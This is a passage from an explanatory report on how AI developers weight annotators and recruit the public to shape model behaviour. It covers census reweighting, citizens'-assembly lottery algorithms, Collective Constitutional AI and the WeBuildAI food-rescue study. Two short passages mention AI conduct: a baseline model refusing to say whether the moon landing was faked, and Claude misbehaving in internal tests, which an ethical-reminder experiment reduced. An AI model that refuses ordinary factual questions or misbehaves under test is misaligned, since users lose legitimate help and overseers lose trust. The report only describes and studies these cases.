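The UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this. Elsewhere, they set quotas to give each region of the world similar representation.

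The ranking of models depended on where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models.

Kirk and colleagues then tested how well a small panel could choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from the UK or US sample, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited different groups. Larger representative panels made better choices than smaller ones. In the US, models chosen by panels of 100 men suited the whole sample less well than models chosen by representative panels of the same size.

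Panels of 100 White Americans seemed to make choices that suited the whole US sample better than those of representative panels, but suited non-White participants worse. This may be because White people are the majority, so a panel made up only of them measures the majority's taste with less noise. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel.

No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared among the first responses, usually alongside three other models.

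The best-known public leaderboards rank models by comparisons that anyone can submit. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a leaderboard that uses census weights instead. All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants. A total of 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. The researchers recruited similar numbers for each of 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

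HUMAINE uses a version of multilevel regression with post-stratification. Each model has a general score θ and an adjustment u for every age, ethnic and political group. The population score is

θ_pop = θ + (1/√3) × (Σ w_age u_age + Σ w_eth u_eth + Σ w_pol u_pol),

where each w is a group's share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. Because the adjustments simply add up, the formula needs only the population shares for each trait separately, as raking does. It also means that the model cannot represent a taste peculiar to, say, older Black Republicans.

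Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among those aged 55 and over it came fifth with Americans and tenth with Britons. A leaderboard with mostly young voters would therefore overstate the model's appeal to the general population. First place was more certain, with a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 28 models.

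### Putting the weights into training

Leaderboards only compare finished models, so to change how a model behaves, a developer has to use the annotator weights in training, either by multiplying each annotator's term in the loss by their weight or by copying some annotations. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach. Its method, population-aligned instance replication, computes post-stratification weights, scales them up and rounds them to whole numbers, then includes each annotation that many times. In the example of the 1,000 annotators, the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 become 1 and 4, so each older person's judgment appears four times.

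Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. Half of the simulated population was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and the other half was more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative training set had six annotations of each tweet from each half. An unbalanced set had six from the less sensitive half and three from the more sensitive half. The corrected set was the unbalanced set with those three included twice.

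The researchers then compared each trained classifier's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the proportion of people who had called it offensive. The corrected set produced nearly the same errors as the representative one. With unbalanced data, the errors were larger and grew as the two halves differed more. But the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions were about equally accurate in every case. A tweet that 80% of people find offensive is still classified as offensive if the classifier predicts 70%. Reweighting changes such decisions only when the proportion is near 50%, as with the 54% approval in the earlier example.

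For hate speech, where only 16.7% of the original annotations were positive, copying did not improve either measure across the full set of tweets, but it did help on tweets the original annotators disagreed about. The test favoured the method, because the researchers knew exactly which annotators belonged to each half and the two halves differed by design. Real demographic groups overlap much more.

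Kim and colleagues group evaluators by which response they like best, instead of by age or ethnicity, and aim to give each response a probability close to the share of people who prefer it. If 45% of the reweighted population prefers one answer and 55% prefers another, ordinary RLHF without further constraints always gives the second, while their method gives the first 45% of the time.

With more than two responses, pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on the share of people who like each one best. If a response wins 30% of comparisons against its toughest rival, at most 30% of people can rank it first. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit, uᵢ, for each response and give that response a probability of uᵢ/Σuⱼ. For example, three responses with limits of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 get probabilities of 46%, 31% and 23%.

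They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, but it never recommended most people's favourites. The proportional method won only 59.9% of the time, but every film's probability was on average at least 49% of its supporters' share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee both some proportionality and choosing an option that beats every other by majority vote.

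Proportional output suits film recommendations better than safety rules, since few people would want a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request 55% of the time. The method also treats the evaluators as the population. If 80% of them are under 40, it reproduces that imbalance, so a developer would still have to reweight the evaluators' comparisons first.

### How much do demographics explain?

These corrections all depend on groups having different opinions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes data that allow an unusually direct check of whether they do. In the smaller of the dataset's two parts, every rater judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed from three age bands and four ethnic categories. They dropped 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgments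 of each conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters (59%) called this unsafe. The rate was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters. The DICES dataset has similar numbers of Black and White raters, whereas the US population is about 12% Black and 58% non-Hispanic White. Weighting the raters to match those shares would lower the overall figure to about 49%, just short of a majority.

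The weighted raters would give only about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones, too few to tell 49% from 51%. Still, the example shows that weighting raters to match a population can reduce the influence of the group most likely to recognise a threat, here because DICES had deliberately over-represented that group.

Gaps this wide are not typical. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets with models that separate differences between raters from differences between items. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained an average of 5.25% of the variation between raters, with 7.41% for the larger part of DICES and 2.73% for PRISM. Most of the variation between raters is therefore among people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

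Two groups can have noticeably different average ratings even when group membership explains little of the variation. If two equally large groups account for 5% of the variation, their averages differ by about 0.45 standard deviations. Reweighting an 80–20 sample to 50–50 would move the overall average by 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.13 standard deviations. That shift could reverse a close decision but not a lopsided one.

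Culture explains some variation between raters that standard demographics do not. Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters' countries into zones with similar values, using an established map based on the World Values Survey. Adding these zones reduced the remaining variation between raters by a further 4.64% on average, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

Other studies suggest that the importance of demographics depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics predicted ratings only weakly in DICES but more strongly in a large toxicity dataset, where age mattered most. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics with consistent effects on toxicity ratings were attitudes to the specific post, such as whether the annotator thought it should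 be removed. Developers cannot post-stratify on these attitudes, because no census records them and they are almost the same thing as the toxicity judgment.

### Population share, equal groups or the worst-served group

Even with perfect data on every group, a developer has to decide what the weights are for. Suppose group A makes up 70% of the population, B 20% and C 10%, and each group gives each of three chatbot styles a score out of 100.

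| Style | A (70%) | B (20%) | C (10%) | Average by population share | Average with equal groups | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 30 | **67** | 50 | 30 |
| Y | 60 | 70 | 40 | 60 | **56.7** | 40 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Weighting by population share selects X. It counts every person equally and gives the highest average satisfaction, but it gives the two smaller groups little protection. Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that a majority in only one of four broad cultural groups would call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of the items in most of the datasets, or about 3% under a stricter definition. A population-weighted majority will usually label such items safe unless that one group makes up most of the target population.

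Weighting groups equally selects Y. This gives smaller groups more influence, but each member of C counts seven times as much as a member of A. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits A into three age groups with identical tastes, X wins instead, by 62 to 58. HUMAINE's formula can produce both kinds of score. Its group adjustments average zero within each trait, so θ alone is the score with groups weighted equally, and adding the census terms gives the score weighted by population share.

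Favouring the worst-served group selects Z. Two training methods from 2024 pursue this goal, which can be written as

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of R_g(π),

where R_g(π) is how well the trained model π satisfies group g. MaxMin-RLHF estimates separate reward models for different groups and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's expected reward. Group robust preference optimisation instead keeps adding weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst.

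In the table, this raises C from 30 to 50 but lowers A from 80 to 50, and average satisfaction across the population falls by 17 points. The method can also favour a group by chance. If a developer measures 20 equally satisfied groups with some error, one will look worst, and training will favour it. A group that rates everything harshly would get the same advantage.

A developer can choose a weighting between these extremes. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from each group's share of the data and ask how badly a choice could perform if up to a fraction ρ of the total weight moved between groups. When ρ is 0, only the original shares matter, and when it is 1, all the weight can move to the worst-served group. Intermediate values suit a developer who knows the population only roughly.

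Khalaf and colleagues' method selects a lottery, which assigns each model a probability of being used. They tested it on HUMAINE, with participants grouped by ethnicity, and on LMArena, a public leaderboard, with users grouped by the language of their prompts. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the version that protected the worst-served language group divided it among four models. On votes held back for testing, increasing ρ improved results for the worst-served groups on both leaderboards and made them modestly worse for the best-served. The experiments tested only the choice among existing models, so they don't show how large this trade-off would be in training.

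### Small groups and unusual volunteers

Weights become unreliable when a group has very few annotators. If a group makes up 5% of the population but only five of 1,000 annotators, each of the five gets a weight of 10, and one careless answer moves the result by a percentage point. Combining traits makes this worse. The toxicity dataset used for jury learning has 17,280 annotators spread across 2,535 combinations of demographic traits, an average of fewer than seven people per combination. Homan and colleagues found that education affected Indigenous raters' ratings differently from other raters', but only ten of the 252 raters were Indigenous.

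Survey researchers often cap large weights, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the original imbalance. Recruiting more people from small groups is better, though it costs more. Using language models in place of these people is cheaper, but Saakyan and colleagues found that models could not reliably predict the judgments of different cultural groups. On the dataset that covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labeled everything unsafe. They were more useful for identifying items on which the groups might disagree, which a developer could then send to human raters.

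A larger sample does not help if the people who volunteer differ from the rest of their group. In the first example, 30% of the older annotators approved of the chatbot's answer. Suppose that older people who do paid tasks online are unusually critical, and that 50% of all older people would approve. The population's true approval rate is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%. The raw figure of 54% was almost right, and reweighting moved it to 45% by giving more weight to the unusually critical older annotators.

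Reweighting adjusts only for the traits used to set the weights, so it works only if annotators resemble the people they represent in every other way that affects their answers. PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited people who had signed up with Prolific. In PRISM's late-2023 survey, 84% of participants had already used a language model, either directly or through another product. A developer could also weight by such experience, but would need reliable population figures for it.

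### Users, citizens or the world

The right weights also depend on which population the developer wants to match. If 80% of a chatbot's users are under 40, the unweighted 54% in the first example is the correct approval rate for users, while 45% is correct for the whole population. Matching users is reasonable for matters that affect only them, such as how long answers should be, but it leaves out the indirect stakeholders discussed earlier.

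Weighting annotators to match current users can also be self-reinforcing. Petrova and colleagues warn that models tuned on feedback from a narrow, technically minded group may suit that group better and put others off. Later feedback would come from an even narrower set of users.

Census weights account for everyone in a country but leave out everyone beyond its borders. HUMAINE covers the US and UK, which together have about 5% of the world's people. PRISM covers many more countries, but about 40% of its participants come from those two. A developer could weight the sample by each country's population or give every country the same total weight. If every country had the same weight, one person in Iceland would count as much as more than 3,000 people in India. Neither choice would make PRISM representative of the world, because all its participants speak English.

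## How are people recruited to write rules for an AI system?

Reweighting can correct answers that a developer has already collected. It is less useful when people draft rules together, because giving someone's vote more weight does not let them make more arguments. Organisers therefore try to balance the group's membership before the work starts. Their most developed methods come from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss a policy question and recommend an answer. AI developers often want a representative panel too, but they have mostly recruited in other ways.

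### From invitation to panel

The simplest method is to draw names from the whole population, giving everyone the same chance of selection. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that such a draw matches the population on average, but a particular panel can still be lopsided. If half the population has a degree, a random panel of 40 has about an 8% chance of giving at least 26 seats to either people with degrees or people without them.

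A bigger distortion arises because most people decline the invitation. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. An organiser invites thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2 to 5% volunteer. The organiser then draws the panel from these volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so the organiser corrects for this with quotas. These set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

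Suppose half of a city's adults are graduates, and the organiser invites 5,000 people from each half. If 4% of the graduates and 1% of the non-graduates volunteer, the pool has 200 graduates and 50 non-graduates. Drawing 40 panel members at random from this pool gives every volunteer a 16% chance of a seat, but the average panel has 32 graduates and eight non-graduates. Reserving 20 seats for each group matches the city's even split, but gives graduate volunteers a 10% chance of a seat and non-graduate volunteers a 40% chance.

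According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), correcting a skewed pool makes exactly equal chances of selection mathematically impossible. The paper adds that unequal chances give volunteers a reason to misreport their traits. In the example, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise their chance from 10% to 39%.

The unequal chances look fairer when one counts everyone invited. Twenty of the 5,000 invited graduates and 20 of the 5,000 invited non-graduates get a seat, so each group has a 0.4% chance overall. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) addresses this kind of fairness across the population. Flanigan and colleagues later judged that its assumptions did not fit current practice, and compared volunteers with each other instead. The 0.4% is also only an average, since somebody who would never volunteer has no chance. Nor can a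 quota ensure that the 50 non-graduates who volunteered think like the 4,950 who did not.

### Making the chances as equal as the quotas allow

Organisers usually set quotas for several traits, which can make it hard to find even one panel that meets them all. Older computer programs added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. These programs usually found a panel, but they did not control anyone's chance of selection.

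A selection method can meet every quota and still give some people no chance of being chosen. In a pool of five people, Ann and Cat are women with degrees, Ben is a man with a degree, Dan is a man without one, and Eve is a woman without one. A panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Only three pairs qualify: Ann and Dan, Cat and Dan, and Ben and Eve. A program that always picked Ben and Eve would give the other three no chance. Giving each pair a one-third chance is fairer. Dan then has a two-thirds chance because he is in two of the pairs, and everyone else has one third. No lottery could raise the lowest chance above one third, because each pair includes someone who appears in no other pair.

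Flanigan and colleagues built an algorithm called LEXIMIN that applies this reasoning to pools of hundreds of volunteers. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as the quotas permit, then the second lowest, and so on. Checking every possible panel would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery among them. It repeatedly adds the panel that would improve fairness most and recalculates the lottery, until no further panel would help. It then draws one panel from the lottery.

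LEXIMIN was compared with LEGACY, an older program, on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so their average chance of selection was 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%. In the median assembly, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a chance below LEXIMIN's minimum.

LEGACY tended to pass over people who belonged to several groups that were over-represented among the volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues found that even if such people volunteered more often, this could not fully offset their lower chance of selection. In the median assembly, the least likely volunteer had a chance of selection more than 100 times smaller than the average. To make up for that, this person would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible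 when the average acceptance rate is already 2 to 5%.

Organisers can also let volunteers check the lottery. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels, and the organisers drew three digits live from lottery machines to choose one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included them.

LEXIMIN and related algorithms are now widely used, but de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that they draw from only a few panels. Incidental details of the program may therefore cause some volunteers to serve together nearly always, or never. Their alternative chooses at random among all the panels that meet the quotas. This gives the same result as drawing names blindly and starting again whenever a quota fails, but their program is far faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

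Volunteers' chances of selection were less equal under this method than under LEXIMIN and its relatives, though more equal than under LEGACY. In return, the panels were more representative on traits without quotas. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely to meet those quotas by chance. They also offer a version that accepts target chances for each volunteer and is as random as those targets allow. The method would matter most to an organiser who suspects the data lack an important trait.

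### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, the resulting model was the first language model trained on principles that the public supplied collectively.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through PureSpectrum, a survey company, rather than by a lottery like those for citizens' assemblies. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let the researchers include race, so they could not set a quota for it or check how closely the sample's racial makeup matched the country's.

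The researchers also screened out people who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, after an earlier trial without this filter produced poor data. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, the best-known product, by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, so the filter may have excluded a large minority who could still have had a stake in how chatbots behave.

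Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Before adding a statement, participants had to vote on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

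During moderation, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and ideas they could not put into practice by changing a constitution, which left 275 statements. One such idea was that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers had a practical reason for leaving it out, but this meant that they decided the matter instead of the participants.

### How group-aware consensus counts people

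Huang and colleagues did not simply keep the statements with the most support. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by placing people who voted alike close together on a map and dividing the map into clusters. Each statement *s* then received a group-aware consensus score,

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s),

which multiplies together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group *g* agrees. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, which two groups reach if 85% of each agrees. A longer constitution at Anthropic would have produced a lower cut-off for the public's statements.

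Suppose one opinion group contains 90% of the participants and the other 10%.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall support | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 0.665 | Excluded |
| Statement B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Included |

Statement A has more supporters, but statement B gets into the constitution. With 1,000 participants, 28 members of the small group could block a statement that everyone else supported, while the large group would need 250 members to do so. For statement A, one extra supporter in the small group raises the score about 12 times as much as one in the large group.

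The rule can still satisfy anonymity. If two participants exchange all their votes, they also exchange places on the map, and every score stays the same. People get extra influence when their votes place them in a small cluster, not because of who they are. With the group weights in the previous section, a developer instead decides in advance which groups to count.

It also means the rule may not protect a demographic minority. If Black participants were spread across both clusters, a principle most of them opposed could still score well. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their results do not show whether this happened.

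A small group can keep out a rule it dislikes, but it cannot get one adopted without enough support from the large group. If everyone in the small group and 40% of the large group want a principle, it scores 0.40 and fails. Two of the starting statements, one about prioritising marginalised communities and one about protecting free speech even for harmful content, have no close counterpart in the final text.

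Small groups also make the scores noisy. The average participant voted on about a seventh of the 275 statements, so each statement would get roughly 14 votes from a group of 100 people. One vote would change the group's agreement by seven percentage points, enough to move many statements across the cut-off. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and using its score as a weight in training, which would have made the cut-off matter less.

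### What the public's principles changed

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded the rest as instructions for choosing between two responses. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles beside Anthropic's own 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's version emphasises objectivity and accessibility more, and more often describes good behaviour than bad.

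The merging was meant to stop any idea from counting several times, but it was incomplete. At least four of the 75 principles are about being truthful or factually accurate, in slightly different words, while only one is about accessibility for disabled people. Other principles give little guidance, such as the one for choosing the response with "the most good qualities".

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two were about equally good at general knowledge and mathematics. The public model scored lower for bias on all nine social dimensions of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question lacks information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's principle on accessibility.

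Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They favoured the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. The public model was more likely to answer contentious factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

With public input, the model's answers to questions from US opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions. Participants may have wanted this, since they asked for impartiality in many of their principles.

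The comparison shows the effect of changing the constitution, but not the effect of how the panel was recruited. A panel that included people unfamiliar with AI might have written similar principles or quite different ones. To find out, the researchers would have had to repeat the process with a second panel. They also did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

The project left out everyone outside the United States, and participants could not require Anthropic to use their text. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports that the company added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

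### Rankings and discussions

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach, in which participants judged examples and the company worked out what rules their judgments implied. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices. They could write in their own language but had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population.

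To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. The figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. As OpenAI acknowledges, the reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec.

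Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Such risks are a good reason not to adopt a rule straight from people's rankings, but OpenAI could have explained them to participants and asked again. It also did not check the final proposals with participants, so they could not say whether it had understood them correctly.

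Other projects relied on discussion. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google DeepMind project that held sessions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States. The researchers left out the general public, for much the same reason that Young gives for starting with the people most likely to be harmed. Such sessions cannot show how many people share the concerns participants raise. The researchers interpreted what participants said, and Google remained free to ignore it.

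Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on larger forums, including one in 2023 that brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss generative AI. Participants read background material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. People in other countries took no part, although Meta's products reach them too, and Meta decided what to do with the results.

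A forum that informs people first has less need to exclude those who know little about AI. Huang and colleagues recommend more education for communities with little exposure to it, and suggest that deliberation could give participants more considered views. The drawback is that members influence each other, so someone who speaks well may sway many votes despite having only one.

### Whom the developers consulted in 2026

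Anthropic wrote its next major constitution largely by itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five staff members as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company sought feedback from external experts and from earlier versions of Claude. It expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions of the constitution.

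The acknowledgements name some of the outside reviewers. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, counted 15, including two Catholic clergymen: Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in California, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop. National Catholic Reporter also names Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I* confirms that he was a reviewer. Anthropic chose the reviewers and could accept or reject their advice, and the public had no vote on the text.

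The form of the new document partly explains the change. The public constitution of 2023 was a list of single sentences, which people could write and vote on separately. The 2026 constitution is a long explanation of how Claude should weigh competing considerations. Willison puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A thousand people cannot easily write such a text by voting on short statements, but they could still vote on its main priorities or on how Claude should handle particular cases.

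Choosing reviewers is a form of expert weighting, and it has the same problem as other expert weighting on contested moral questions. There is no agreed test for which traditions should have a reviewer, or how many.

Anthropic consulted more widely later in the year. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution, among other things. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as a person's external conscience, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests when the reminder was built into its decisions. Anthropic has not yet established how much of the improvement came from the reminder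 and how much from pausing. The example shows how a few well-chosen people can contribute a useful idea without representing anyone.

Critics have focused on who has the final say. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, observes that the constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that build on Claude, and ranks those businesses' instructions above users' prompts. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, calls the document heartening and earnest but deeply alarming. She wants enforceable protections and outside supervision. Recruiting more varied reviewers would not meet either objection, because Anthropic would still decide which advice to take.

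OpenAI also keeps the final decision inside the company. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says any employee can propose a change and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside problems found in testing, new products and revised safety policies. The company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

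### Recruiting through contacts

Anthropic's reliance on invited experts and organised groups is common in participatory AI, the practice of involving affected people in the design of AI systems. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined 37 such projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use a system or label its data. The researchers usually did the recruiting themselves, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups.

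All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One said a colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another used cold calls despite their poor success rate, because keeping to familiar contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". An organisation that already has a community's trust can reach members who would ignore a stranger's invitation. But the organisation also influences who hears about the project, and people who belong to no organisation may never do so.

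Some groups are left out because including them takes too long. One project that built a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients, whose connection to the tool was less direct. An interviewee regretted omitting a group whose inclusion might have added years to the study, and thought that even a small, biased sample of that group would have been better than none. Using such a sample is reasonable if the aim is to discover problems nobody else has noticed, but riskier if the developer treats those few people's votes as the group's opinion.

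Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety and found the interviewees through their own contacts, so the findings do not show how common each practice is. Several of the projects did not record who recruited the participants or how. An organiser who runs a lottery can publish the number of invitations, the response rate and the quotas, which lets outsiders work out each group's chance of a seat. When a developer recruits through contacts and keeps no record, nobody can calculate those chances or tell whether an absent group declined or never received an invitation.

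## What happens when stakeholders set the voting weights themselves?

Developers and researchers usually decide how much each participant counts, even when they recruit widely. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the participants how much each should count. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to recipient organisations such as shelters and food pantries.

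The charity's dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. About 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly. But sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives, so the groups involved had different interests in how the algorithm worked.

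### Models that vote on people's behalf

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions gave facts about each organisation, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since its last donation.

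The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's answers. If x lists the facts about an organisation and βᵢ lists how much person i cares about each fact, the organisation's score is βᵢ · x. In the version that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the study's authors, sets out, the probability that person i prefers organisation x to organisation y is

Φ(βᵢ · x − βᵢ · y),

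where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which does the same job here as the logistic function in a reward model.

Besides having a model fitted to their answers, participants could write a scoring rule by hand. Of the fifteen people who finished the study and compared the two, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of people's answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Eight people left early, but the models fitted to their answers were still used in the vote.

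For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m organisations, a ranking gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second and none to the last. With a weight wᵢ for each person, organisation x scores

B(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (m − rankᵢ(x)).

A dispatcher sees the 12 organisations with the most points and makes the final choice. The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the models. If two organisations' true scores are far enough apart, mistakes in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse their order.

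### The weights they chose

Lee and colleagues asked participants, five in a workshop and others in interviews, whether every group's opinion should count equally. All but one participant wanted the weights to depend on people's roles. The researchers averaged the proposed weights and divided each group's total equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share if all models counted equally | Average weight chosen | Votes per model, out of 100 |
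|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave staff the most weight, because staff run the operation and know the whole system best. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last, because donors have no part in what happens after the food leaves their doors. But at most three donors gave an opinion, since only two reached the final interview and a third attended the workshop. Participants gave recipients and volunteers similar weights. Recipients have to be willing to accept the food, and volunteers deal with both donors and recipients.

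These reasons mix knowledge with involvement. The argument from knowledge resembles the case for giving experts more weight, except that nobody tested whether staff made better judgments. The proportionality principle would weight people by what they have at stake, which is different from how involved they are. A dispatcher is closely involved in every delivery but may have little personal stake in which pantry gets a box of bread.

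The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally did not know how food rescue worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Because that group's weight was divided equally, an after-school programme with 20 clients a month and an animal shelter each had three votes, the same as a pantry with 500 clients a month.

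The sample was also small and friendly to the charity, since its members had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. All but one were white. A staff member took part in the workshop that discussed the weights, which may have made it awkward to argue that staff should get less weight.

Concentrating weight on three people made the result depend heavily on how the researchers measured those people's views. One staff member's fitted model emphasised travel time, while her handwritten rule favoured poor areas. She chose the fitted model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her choice decided how 15.3 votes would be cast, more than all six donors had combined. The 23 weighted models are about as precise as 12 equally weighted ones, by the effective sample size formula used earlier.

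### Where the food would have gone

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers' decisions. The table includes the Gini index, which here is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
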